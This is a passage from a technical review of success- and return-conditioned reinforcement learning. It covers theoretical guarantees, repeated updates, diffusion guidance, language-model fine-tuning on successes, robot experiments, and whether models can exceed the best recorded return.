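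Ordinary supervised learning needs only the equivalent of realizability. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning? (2022)* describes completeness as very restrictive and "unlikely to hold in practice, but seemingly necessary". A larger network is not a safe remedy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding one function to a complete family can make it incomplete, because applying the update to the new function may give a result outside the family. They also note that standard methods can diverge when such conditions fail.

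Foster and colleagues then proved that realizability and good data are not enough by themselves. In their worst-case examples, the learner has two actions and must choose between only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The data cover every state that any policy can reach. Even so, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The data in these examples include misleading states that no policy can reach. In a second theorem, the data exclude such states, but the number of samples needed still grows either with the number of states or exponentially in other quantities.

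These results concern data made up of separate transitions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) shows that a moderate amount of data is enough in one setting if it consists of complete trajectories. In that setting, the Q-values of every policy are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. A moderate amount of data is not enough there if it consists of separate transitions. This complicates the contrast that Brandfonbrener and colleagues draw. A complete trajectory contains all of its transitions and their order, so learning from whole trajectories is not a disadvantage in itself. Return-conditioned training loses information because it compresses the rest of each trajectory into one number.

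Zhou and colleagues compared the network sizes that the two methods need in a series of deterministic worlds with more and more states. In these worlds, the best policy and the correct Q-values follow a simple pattern, but the rewards for individual steps are irregular. A conditioned network with a small, fixed number of hidden units can represent the best policy in all of them, while a Q-network that satisfies completeness needs a number of units proportional to the number of states. If the Q-network initially outputs zero everywhere, the new Q-values after one step of dynamic programming equal the rewards, so the network has to reproduce every irregularity in them, even though the correct Q-values are simple.

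The advantage depends on the recordings containing an optimal run. When Zhou and colleagues removed such runs, both methods did badly. In a maze where the recorded runs averaged 40.7 points and the best earned 71.8, the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 with little variation between training runs. CQL, the value-based method, averaged 34.8, less than the data, and was erratic, with a standard deviation of 24.9. On three robot-arm tasks where each recording showed only half of the job, CQL sometimes combined the halves, succeeding 11% to 34% of the time, while the Decision Transformer never succeeded.

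The theoretical rates are also mixed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their bound for conditioning with the best one they know for dynamic programming. The dynamic programming bound has no term for return coverage and requires neither a deterministic world nor a well-chosen target, but the version of the algorithm it covers takes too much computation to run. For the practical version, the error bound shrinks with the fifth root of the amount of data, slightly slower than the fourth root for conditioning. Nobody has shown that either rate is the best possible.

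### Can conditioning borrow the missing step?

Liu and colleagues dispute that the gap is permanent. They drop the consistency assumption, under which the agent chooses one target at the start and subtracts rewards from it. At each state the agent reaches, their method estimates the highest return-to-go that recorded runs achieved from there and requests it. In a deterministic world, this does at least as well as any consistent target in the data, because the agent can switch to a better run whenever it reaches a state on one.

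A stronger version also relabels the recordings, working backwards from the end of each run. The new label for a step is the larger of two numbers:

- the reward plus the best label found at the next state in any run
- the reward plus the new label of the next step in the same run

In a deterministic world, H − 1 passes of this relabelling produce the best policy that can be made from the recorded actions. Liu and colleagues present this as closing the theoretical gap without dynamic programming, because each pass uses only the labels from the previous pass, not optimal values. But the first rule works as dynamic programming does, by computing a state's label from its successor's and carrying information from one run to another. Their proof is better evidence that conditioning works once something else has supplied the step-by-step calculation than that conditioning makes the calculation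 unnecessary.

Their analysis of limited data still requires return coverage, now for the best recorded return from each state. In 100 recordings of the four-state world, the highest return would usually follow the bad first move, so without relabelling their method would usually start with that move too. They also acknowledge that in stochastic environments the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily far from optimal, and leave that problem open.

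## The view that conditioning is one cautious step of policy improvement

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asked what conditioning achieves when it does not find the best policy. He proved that it takes one step from the behaviour policy towards a better one, and that no other step of the same size, by a particular measure, has a larger predicted gain. On this view, the model responds to a request by correcting the recorded behaviour. The correction can be large or tiny depending on the data, and an operator who wants more improvement has to repeat the procedure with new runs.

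### What a single update optimises

Russo considers runs that end in either success or failure. Success might mean a correct answer, a goal reached or a return of exactly 6. Write V(s) for the probability that the behaviour policy succeeds from state s, and Q(s, a) for the probability that it succeeds after taking action a there. With unlimited data, a model that imitates only the successful runs learns the policy

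π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

This is the formula for the ideal conditioned policy, with success as the target. Training only on successful runs and conditioning on success therefore lead to the same ideal policy. The two methods can differ only in what a network learns from the unsuccessful runs.

Since Q(s, a) cannot exceed 1, the update multiplies an action's probability by at most 1 / V(s). If the recorded agent succeeds half the time, no action can become more than twice as likely.

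The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much it raises or lowers the chance of success compared with the recorded agent's usual behaviour. The first-order gain of a new policy is the average advantage of its actions, summed over the states that the recorded agent visits. It only estimates the real improvement, because the new policy will visit somewhat different states. Trust-region methods, such as Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), therefore maximise the first-order gain while limiting how much the policy changes.

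Russo proves that conditioning on success solves a problem of this kind exactly. The measure of distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which at a state s is

χ²(s) = sum over actions of (π(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s)

The limit applies to the total of χ²(s) over the states that successful runs visit. The training data determines this limit, whereas in TRPO an engineer chooses it.

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula for π₊ gives

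π₊(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / V(s)

so the update changes each action's probability, in proportion, by the action's advantage relative to V(s). The χ² divergence is a weighted sum of the squares of these proportional changes. For a fixed sum of squares, the gain is largest when the changes are proportional to the advantages, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Because the χ² divergence divides by β(a | s), it grows quickly when a new policy raises the probability of a rare action. Suppose the recorded agent took some action once in a million times. If the χ² divergence is limited to 1, the new policy can take that action at most about 0.1% of the time. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of distance between policies, would allow almost 10%.

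### Action-influence

The size of the step depends on what Russo calls action-influence. At a state s, it is the variance of Q(s, a) over the recorded agent's choices of action, divided by V(s)². It measures how much those choices affected the chance of success. It is zero if the recorded agent always took the same action there, or if every action it took was equally good.

Russo shows that these three quantities are equal at every state:

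- the average advantage of the updated policy's actions, divided by V(s)
- the χ² divergence between the updated policy and the behaviour policy
- the action-influence of the behaviour policy

In the maze, for example, suppose success means a return of 6 from square A. Of the recorded robots, 80% went right and succeeded 10% of the time, while 20% went down and succeeded 60% of the time, so V is 0.2. The variance of Q is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, and dividing by 0.2² gives an action-influence of 1. The conditioned model goes right 40% of the time and down 60%, so the χ² divergence is 0.4²/0.8 + 0.4²/0.2 = 1. If the robot then carried on as the recorded robots did, it would succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is 0.2 more than V, a relative gain of 1.

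The model also conditions its later moves on success, and Russo proves that the full relative improvement is at least as large as the action-influence. In the maze the improvement is much larger, because the conditioned model always earns 6, which raises its success rate from 0.2 to 1.

Russo's example is a slot machine with two arms, which pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a single pull. The recorded agent pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5. Among its successes, 50.5% came from the better arm, so the conditioned model pulls that arm 50.5% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.505² + 0.495² = 0.50005. The action-influence is 0.0001, and the update closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Comparing the two arms' average payoffs and always pulling the better one would close the whole gap.

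Conditioning does so little here because the outcome depends almost entirely on luck, whereas in the maze it depends only on the robot's moves. This fits the earlier finding that conditioning works best in nearly deterministic worlds, but Russo's guarantee also holds in stochastic ones, where the ideal update may achieve little but never lowers the success rate. An engineer can also detect a failed update without running new trials by computing the χ² divergence between the old and new models. If it is close to zero, so is the first-order gain.

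The guarantee applies to the exact policy π₊, which a network trained on limited data only approximates. It also assumes that the behaviour policy can succeed from every state, so it does not cover a request that no recorded run fulfilled.

The guarantee also covers only success as the labels define it. For tasks with graded scores, Russo shows that labelling each run a success with probability equal to its return divided by the maximum return preserves the original objective, so the update improves the average return. Counting a run as successful when its return exceeds a threshold can produce a larger step, but too high a threshold can favor actions with more variable returns over actions with higher average returns.

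### Repeating the update

After an update, the new policy can collect new runs, and conditioning those on success gives a second update. On the slot machine, each update multiplies the odds on the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so after k updates the odds are (0.505/0.495)^k. The policy needs about 230 updates to choose the better arm 99% of the time.

| Updates | Chance of pulling the better arm | Success rate |
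|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50000 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.50005 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.50050 |
| 50 | 73% | 0.50231 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.50381 |
| 230 | 99% | 0.50490 |

Russo left open where repeated updates lead in general. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, answered this for worlds with finitely many states and actions. They prove that no state's value falls from one update to the next, and that the values converge to those of the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took. The world can be stochastic, but the result assumes that updates are exact and, as in Russo's theorem, that the starting policy earns something from every state.

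They also give an upper bound on the number of updates needed to get within ε of the best value. For a single decision, such as the slot machine, the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and it grows faster if the two best actions have nearly equal values. For a 99% chance of pulling the better arm, the bound is about 460 updates, twice as many as are needed.

For tasks with many decisions, where later rewards count for less, the bound on the number of updates is proportional to (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the task. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, and the best action in the least promising state is initially worth half of the maximum value, the formula gives p ≈ 98. A bound that large has no practical use, though the true number of updates may be far smaller. Standard dynamic programming needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε).

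Brun and Sun suggest that changing the policy slowly can be useful, because it never entirely drops an action it started with. Its own runs therefore keep providing evidence about every such action. They also point out that the older method of reward-weighted regression makes the same update. In 2022, Štrupl and colleagues proved that this method converges, but did not establish how many updates it needs.

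The four-state world of Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows what repetition adds in sequential decisions. Continuing earns twice as much after the good first move as after the bad one, but the recorded agent usually stops too early to benefit. Suppose runs last 20 steps and each is labeled a success with probability proportional to its return.

After one update, the agent always continues, because stopping earns nothing. It makes the good first move only 18% of the time, down from 50%, because in the recordings the bad move earned 4.5 times as much on average. Its average return still rises from 0.3 to 11.2 points. Under the new policy, the good first move earns twice as much as the bad one, so each later update doubles the odds of the good move. After the tenth update, the agent makes the good move 99% of the time and earns 19 points when it does, a return that the recorded agent would get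 about once in 20 billion billion runs.

Each update after the first needs runs from the updated policy, so a Decision Transformer trained once on fixed recordings gets only one. Raising the target return changes the event it conditions on but doesn't add a second update. Computing later updates from the old recordings would require estimating how well a policy that never acted would have done, which is the kind of value estimate that supporters of conditioning wanted to avoid.

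### Many goals at once

Brun and Sun's theorem applies to a single definition of success that stays the same in every round. Goal-conditioned models usually train on many goals together, and the updated model can then be worse than the one that collected the data.

Suppose a robot can go left or right. Going left takes it to X with probability 0.6 and to Y with probability 0.4, and going right does the reverse. The current model goes left 90% of the time when asked for X and right 90% of the time when asked for Y, so it fulfils 58% of requests. The procedure collects runs with equal numbers of requests for each place, relabels each run with the place the robot reached, and retrains the model on them. The robot went left in half of these runs, so when asked for X, the retrained model goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6. It fulfils only 52% of requests, and repeating the procedure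 doesn't change that.

The retrained model improves on the pooled behaviour, which reached X 50% of the time. Russo's guarantee covers only improvement over the pooled behaviour, which was worse than the model that collected the runs.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* by splitting the method into two steps. Training on relabelled runs first averages the policies for all the goals, then improves on that average for each goal. The improvement step always helps, but the loss from averaging can be larger. In their example with two tasks, the updated policies earn about 13% less reward than the originals. They also construct a case in which every further round lowers the chance of achieving the desired outcome.

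Averaging does no harm when different goals take the agent through different states, and it can help when the goals call for similar actions. It also does little harm when outcomes are deterministic. If going left always led to X, the relabelled runs that reached X would all have gone left, however often the robot went right overall. This is probably why Štrupl and colleagues needed near determinism in their 2025 proof about models trained on many requests, while Brun and Sun did not.

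If only one goal matters, the simplest remedy is to request it in every round, which removes the averaging. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second model on the same runs without telling it the goal. They divide the first model's probability for each action by the second's, then multiply by the probability under the policy that collected the data. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.6/0.5 for going left and 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 for going right, or 93% and 7% after rescaling. The success rate rises from 58% to 58.6%, and repeating the procedure brings it close to 60%, the best possible.

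Their proof that this correction works also requires discarding runs in which the policy for the requested goal differs too much from the policy for the goal that the run reached. They skipped this step in their experiments. On the benchmark tasks of Ghosh and colleagues, the correction made almost no difference, with a median improvement of 3%. When they skewed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, the median improvement was 149%, and when they skewed the goals it was 62%. They suspect that existing benchmarks are accidentally easy for the uncorrected method because the benchmark data are close to uniform.

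The same reasoning applies to fixed recordings from several sources. If experts and beginners both contributed, a model that conditions only on the current state improves on their mixture, but not necessarily on the experts. Russo notes that including the history of the run in the state avoids this problem.

### Guidance

Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, can also strengthen a single update at test time. It is used with diffusion models, which produce an image or a robot's movement by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The network trains both with and without a condition such as "success". The procedure then subtracts the output without the condition from the output with it, multiplies the difference by a weight w, and adds the result to the output without the condition. A weight of 0 reproduces the recorded behaviour, a weight of 1 is plain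 conditioning, and higher weights exaggerate the effect of the condition.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, showed that guidance corresponds to the policy

π_w(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × f(A(s, a))^w

where A is the advantage and f is a function that never decreases as the advantage grows. They prove that any such policy is at least as good as the recorded one. Because w takes effect only at test time, engineers can try many strengths with a single trained network.

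On the slot machine, a guidance weight of 230 gives the same policy as 230 updates, because the two arms' success rates never change. In tasks with several decisions, guidance and repeated updates can lead to different policies. Guidance in the four-state world raises the recorded agent's values to a higher power, and by those values the bad first move is 4.5 times as good as the good one. A weight of 3 reduces the chance of the good first move to about 1%. As the weight grows, the return approaches 9.5 points, while with repeated updates it approaches 19. Even unlimited guidance only chooses the action that would be best if the recorded agent took over afterwards.

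Frans and colleagues found that higher weights improved performance up to a point, after which performance broke down. Their method for goal-reaching tasks needs no value function. It trains one network to imitate recorded actions with and without the goal, then exaggerates the difference. This sometimes doubled the success rate compared with ordinary goal-conditioned imitation.

Their theory does not explain all of the gains. In the experiments with learned values, they used the simplest f, which is 1 for actions with a non-negative advantage and 0 for the rest. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so under the formula the weight should not matter, yet changing it still improved results.

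*Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) brings the same adjustable weight to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not use diffusion. *ReGuide* (2026) alternates between guiding a diffusion policy with a learned model of how the world responds to actions and retraining the policy on the resulting runs.

### Fine-tuning language models on their successes

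Developers of language models use success conditioning on a large scale. They sample several answers from a model, keep those that a checker or a scoring model rates highly, and fine-tune the model on them. Russo's examples include Meta's Llama models and STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches a correct final answer.

His theory applies directly to text generation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and adding a token to the text is deterministic. If success depends only on the text, a model that matched π₊ exactly would succeed every time after one update.

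Real models fall short because they only approximate π₊. Russo proves that in deterministic worlds, an approximate model's success rate is within √(Δ/2) of π₊'s, where Δ is the model's excess prediction loss summed over the whole answer. For this bound to guarantee a success rate within 0.1 of π₊'s, Δ must be at most 0.02, an average of 0.00002 per token in a 1,000-token answer. If Δ is ten times as large, the possible shortfall rises to about 0.32.

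Russo also connects this practice to policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that most increases its success rate. If developers draw fresh samples after every small training step, fine-tuning on successes moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. If they take many steps on one batch of samples, the model moves towards the π₊ of the model that produced the batch. Generating and checking answers often takes far more resources than training on them, so reusing a batch can be worthwhile.

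### Robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a related method to improve a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which the robot first attempts a task, sometimes with a person taking over to correct it. They then train a value function on all the runs so far to predict how many steps remain until success, and use it to estimate the advantage of each action. They label an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. They train the policy on all the labeled actions, and at test time the operator requests positive ones.

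This method relies on value estimates, which the original approach was meant to avoid, but they allow it to mark a bad action within a successful run or a good one within a failed run. The value function learns directly from how runs ended, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues concede that a more conventional estimate could be better in principle, but found theirs simple and highly reliable.

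On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One round of new data was often enough for a large improvement. The robot's practice and the human corrections also contributed, so these figures do not measure the effect of conditioning alone.

Amin and colleagues used plain conditioning by default. They warn that high guidance weights can push movements to the extremes of the data and make the robot move aggressively, so they preferred to raise the threshold for a positive label.

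Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, got weaker results from the same method on five simulated tasks for robots with multi-fingered hands. They started from an earlier Physical Intelligence model that succeeded 69.5% of the time. After one round of data collection, the advantage-conditioned method reached 69.6%, while fine-tuning on successful runs lowered success to 63.9%. That drop came from a task with tongs, where success fell from 62.7% to 22.7%; the other four tasks improved slightly. Russo's guarantee doesn't rule out such a drop because it covers only exact updates. The comparison is not conclusive, since Zhan and colleagues were testing these methods as baselines for their own and trained each only once.

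Their own method trains on successful actions and learns to predict video of both successes and failures. They tried guidance with it on two of the tasks. On one, folding a pair of glasses, constant guidance reduced the success rate from 73.3% to 52.0%. Switching guidance on only when the robot stopped making progress raised the rate to 77.3%.

They also tested their method on real robots. The task was to pick up one of four objects from one of nine positions with one of two kinds of hand, which gave 72 combinations, with ten attempts at each. The initial model succeeded at least once in 29 of the combinations. After two rounds of collecting data and retraining, the success rate in those 29 rose from 51.0% to 71.7%, while in the other 43 it stayed at zero. We would expect this from Brun and Sun's result if the initial model never took the necessary actions in those 43, although ten failures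 cannot rule out that it took them very rarely.

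## Can a model deliver a higher return than any in its data?

Every guarantee so far covers requests that some recorded run fulfilled. For a return above any in the data, the formula for the ideal policy gives 0/0, which is undefined. Rawat describes such a request as extrapolation that the training objective does not constrain. Two networks that give the same outputs for every recorded return get the same training score, however much they differ at higher returns.

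Suppose a robot earns 10 points per unit of motor effort. Its recorded effort ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so its returns range from 1 to 5. Each of the three networks below fits these recordings perfectly. An operator then requests 8 points.

| What the network learned | Effort at a request of 8 | Return if more effort always pays | Return if the robot falls above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is a tenth of the request | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
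| The same up to 5 points, then constant | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same up to 5 points, then falling at the same rate | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

The recordings are identical in the two worlds, so they cannot determine which of the three networks is best. Which one results depends on the network's design and training details.

### Requested and achieved returns

Researchers can test this directly by training one model, giving it a series of target returns and plotting the return it achieves for each. Chen and colleagues did this for the Decision Transformer in 2021, on Atari games and on the D4RL datasets that record an agent's training history. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, the model achieved a higher return than the best episode in its data when asked for one, which Chen and colleagues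 took as evidence that it can sometimes extrapolate.

The Seaquest result is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2022 another group's modified RvS network also beat the best recorded return on that game, with a score of 1.4 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. The Decision Transformer had scored 2.5, and plain imitation, which receives no target, had scored 2.1. If 1.4 is above the best recorded run, then so is 2.1, and most of the Decision Transformer's improvement over the data did not come from the return it was asked for.

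A model that only imitates can earn a higher return than any run in its data by leaving out the mistakes. Suppose a recorded agent plays 1,000 steps, earns a point for each correct move and slips at random on 10% of them. Its average return is 900, and the best of 1,000 runs will be around 930. A network that always makes the agent's most likely move earns 1,000. This may or may not be what happens in Seaquest, but any claim of extrapolation needs a comparison with a model that isn't given a target return.

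*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the RvS network with the Decision Transformer on three Walker datasets across a range of target returns. RvS typically followed the target up to about the highest return in the data. At higher targets, it held its performance on the dataset from a mediocre policy and on the one that adds expert runs, but its performance dropped quickly on the training-history dataset, where most runs have low returns. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed level on all three.

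The drop can be severe. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return for each dataset and reported an average RvS score of 71.7 over the nine D4RL walking and running datasets. When Nguyen and colleagues instead requested the expert's return on every dataset, the average was 64.6. RvS scored 16.2 on HalfCheetah's mediocre dataset and −0.4 on its training-history dataset, slightly worse than random behaviour. Imitating the best 10% of the runs scores 42.9 and 40.8 on those two datasets.

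Two features of RvS probably contribute, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test either. First, the target is the average reward needed per remaining step, which rises whenever the robot falls behind. If an operator requests 12,000 points over 1,000 steps and the robot earns 5 points a step, the target starts at 12 points a step and rises to 19 by the halfway point and 75 with 100 steps left. A request that began outside the data therefore moves further away from it.

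Second, the network uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. So for a fixed state, the graph of the predicted action against the target is made up of straight segments. Past the last bend, the action follows a single straight line that eventually leaves the range of movements the motors can carry out. This is the case in the first row of the table above, in an environment where too much effort makes the robot fall.

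### Why the Decision Transformer stays level

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer stays steady when asked for extreme returns because its action hardly depends on the requested return. The transformer's input sequence has a separate token for each return-to-go, state and action. For each prediction, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the states and earlier actions are enough to predict the next action well, training can leave the return tokens with almost no weight, so an extreme return does no damage.

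To test this, they changed only the tokens, joining the return and the state at each step into one so that the transformer could not use the state without also taking in the return. Its performance then correlated strongly with the requested return and degraded quickly once the request went beyond the data. This result, averaged over ten training runs, supports their explanation that the transformer had stayed steady because the return, as a separate token, could be left out.

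The experiment does not show how the fused version fails, but the original design suggests one possibility. Chen and colleagues pass each input through a linear layer and then normalise the resulting vector, which fixes its size. A very large return by itself then produces nearly the same vector as one twice as large, which would also help keep the original model's performance steady as the target rises. If the fused version kept this step, a large enough return would take up most of the combined vector, and the model would choose its action with little information about where the robot is. How much this matters at the targets people use depends on the learned weights.

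Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) later measured the attention directly in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*. They trained the original model on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, whose runs had very diverse returns. In the first attention layer, most of the weight went to the state tokens and very little to the returns. They then requested several different returns, ran 100 episodes for each, and tracked the return-to-go, which ends at zero if the robot earns exactly the requested return. For every target it ended far below zero, so the robot had earned much more than they had requested.

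In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) repeated the sweep on D4RL with the Decision Transformer and several of its variants, using 30 runs per target. They consistently found a large gap between the requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return barely changed with the requested return.

This contradicts the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported for HalfCheetah five years earlier. One possible reason is that they used a training history, which contains runs of widely varying quality, so the return helps predict the action. In recordings from a single policy, the returns are all similar, so the label carries little information and a network loses nothing by ignoring it. The later sweep also covers variants with additional components. The same architecture can track its target closely in one experiment and barely respond to it in another,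 so the 2021 curves don't establish a general property of the method.

### Steady and responsive models

The two sweeps measure steadiness and responsiveness. A model is steady if an excessive request does not lower its return, and responsive if its return rises and falls by the same amount as the request. In the robot effort example, the second network is steady above 5 points and responsive below that. A network that applied an effort of 0.5 whatever the request would be steady but not responsive.

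The standard benchmark cannot tell these two apart. Researchers request one high return, usually the expert's, and report the score. A model whose actions never depend on the target does well on this test if it has learned good behaviour from the data, because it earns its usual return whatever the target. The Decision Transformer's performance stays level as the target rises above the dataset's maximum, but this is therefore not evidence of extrapolation. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly aim for less than an ideal response. They want performance at least not to fall when the target exceeds the maximum.

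Some uses require a model to match the requested return, even when it could earn more. Tanaka and colleagues want a single model that can play a video game at any requested standard, so that beginners and experts both get a suitable opponent. Tracking targets more closely can also lower scores. The Decision Transformer overshot every target on the ant dataset, so a model that tracked those targets more closely would have to earn less.

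### A remedy for the collapse

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, which they call ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), has two parts. The first changes how often training uses each run. The procedure sorts the runs into 20 bins by return, and picks a bin with probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ)

f is the share of runs in the bin, r is their average return, and r* is the best return in the data. The constant λ is 0.01, and κ is r* minus the 90th-percentile return. The first factor gives less weight to bins with very few runs, and the second gives less to bins with low returns. Suppose the best return is 100, the 90th percentile is 60, half the runs are in a bin that averages 0, and 1% are in a bin that averages close to 100. Training then draws from the top bin about six times as often as from the bottom one, although the bottom one holds 50 times as many runs.

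The second part deals with the undefined formula. It takes runs from the top 5% by return and adds a random amount to their labels, large enough that each run's starting label at least equals the best return in the data. It then penalises the network for any difference between its predicted action and the recorded one. This trains the network to imitate the best runs when asked for an excessive return.

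Reweighting alone raised performance at high targets, especially on the training-history data, but performance still fell quickly for targets above the highest return in the data. With the penalty added, performance stayed level. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the penalty to the top half of the runs, or to all of them, the results on Walker's training-history data were poor because the network learned to take the actions of bad runs when given high targets.

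They requested the expert's return on every dataset and trained each model ten times:

| Dataset | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker, training history | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, training history | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
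| Average of all nine | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The average rose by 18% for RvS and by 8% for the Decision Transformer. Over 60% of the gain for RvS came from the first two rows, where the unmodified network had collapsed. The remedy prevented that collapse, and the new scores there, 42.2 and 40.4, are almost the same as those from imitating the best 10% of runs. CQL's average of 80.6 was still higher.

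The penalty teaches the network to treat every excessive request as a request for the best recorded behaviour, so the network loses much of the response that a higher target was supposed to produce. An operator could get a similar effect by capping the request at the best return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues object that a cap rules out extrapolation and that the best target for RvS varies; on one Walker dataset it was 0.8 times the maximum. Their penalty competes with the ordinary training objective, so some extrapolation remains possible. Its weight has to be moderate, because a weight of zero allowed the collapse and a weight ten times the standard one also reduced performance.

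Nguyen and colleagues' evidence that extrapolation survives comes from Atari. On Qbert and Seaquest, where the recordings are poor, they requested five times the best recorded return. The unmodified RvS network scored −0.4 and 0.2. With both parts of the remedy it scored 19.1 and 1.4, which they report is far above the best returns in the data. However, plain imitation does about as well on both games, scoring 17.3 on Qbert. They concluded in 2022 that strong generalisation beyond the data remained an open question, as did whether it is possible at all.

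### Feeding the return to the model

Since 2024, several groups have tried to make the transformer respond to the return without making it fragile. Tanaka and colleagues separate the returns from the states and actions. The transformer processes the states and actions as usual, and a second attention step then puts all its weight on the returns. Another step scales and shifts each state and action by amounts computed from the return at the same moment. Across the targets they tested, the average gap between the requested and achieved return was 54.9% smaller than the Decision Transformer's on simulated robots and 34.4% smaller on Atari. Each of these two added steps also helped on its own.

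In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, a follow-up to their paper on decoupling the return, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merge the return with the state before the transformer processes the sequence. Appending the return to the state as a raw number did not work, but it worked to convert the number first into a vector about half as wide as the transformer's internal representation. A form of attention between the returns and the states worked better still. On six tasks with a simulated hand, the average score rose from 32.2 for the Decision Transformer to 53.1.

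These scores come from one fixed target per task, so they show a better policy at that target but not whether the model is more responsive to changes in the target. The paper reports that users generally set the starting target above the theoretical maximum return, and that targets much too high or too low reduce performance. Users who set an unreachable target hope the model will treat it as a request for the best possible return.

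Yang and Zhang train the model directly to respond to the requested return. They add a learned Q-function and penalize the model when a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower Q-value. During training, they shift all the returns in a sequence up or down by a random amount and compare the Q-values of the actions the model predicts with the original and shifted returns. The penalty equals the difference between the two Q-values.

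The restriction greatly reduces the number of policies that training has to choose between. With 10 actions and 10 possible targets in a state, there are 10 billion ways to assign an action to each target, but only 92,378 of them never assign a lower-value action to a higher target. Yang and Zhang combine this reduction with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data, which shrinks as the number of candidate policies falls. That bound gives no guarantee for a return that never occurred in the data, however few policies remain. The penalty is also zero for a model that takes the same action at every target, so it doesn't require the model to choose better actions at higher targets.

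A second theorem concerns extreme requests. If the data cover every action and the learned Q-function is fixed, the model's action approaches the one with the highest Q-value as the requested return grows without limit. Under these assumptions, an extremely high request produces the best behaviour the Q-function can identify instead of an arbitrary one, and raising the request further has almost no effect. Whether the model then outperforms the best recorded run depends on the accuracy of the Q-function.

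A model with a Q-function can still ignore the requested return. In the same sweep, earlier variants that directly train the transformer to raise its Q-value reached high returns but tended to do so whatever the target. Yang and Zhang report that their own model tracks the target much better and can make HalfCheetah run at specified speeds when only the requested return changes. If the training data include faster and slower running, this is a demanding test of response to the target but only a mild test of extrapolation.

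### A robot asked for more than its labels contained

O'Mahoney, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) tested a target outside the training range more directly in *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models*. They trained a diffusion model to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a million simulated steps of walking and a million of crawling. The recorded policies had followed random speed commands, but the model did not receive those commands. The researchers labelled each moment with a return that measured how closely the robot kept to one chosen speed over the next 50 steps. At test time, the operator requested the highest return and used classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect.

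Normally they rescaled the labels to run from 0 to 1 and requested 1. In one experiment they skipped the rescaling, so the labels ran from 0.07 to 0.68, and still requested 1. The average speed-tracking reward was 0.83, close to the standard version's 0.85 and well above the 0.56 the same model earned without a target. The network therefore responded to an unseen target in the right direction and by a useful amount.

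But the robot became much less stable. The average number of early terminations per simulated robot rose from 0.16 to 0.57. O'Mahoney and colleagues attribute this to guidance, which makes larger adjustments at each step when the request is further from the data. Large adjustments push the movements away from those that keep the robot upright. They report each model at its best guidance weight, so a poorly chosen weight could have given worse results.

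The experiment is also an easier test than it seems. Both versions trained on the same movements, and only the labels differed. The best recorded movements were labeled 1 in the first version and 0.68 in the second. The second version could meet a request for 1 by producing those same movements, and the similar rewards suggest that this is roughly what happened. The result shows that a network can continue a trend in its labels, but not that the robot tracked its speed better than in the best recordings. O'Mahoney and colleagues conclude that their model can interpolate between skills but "cannot extrapolate and maximise out-of-distribution rewards".

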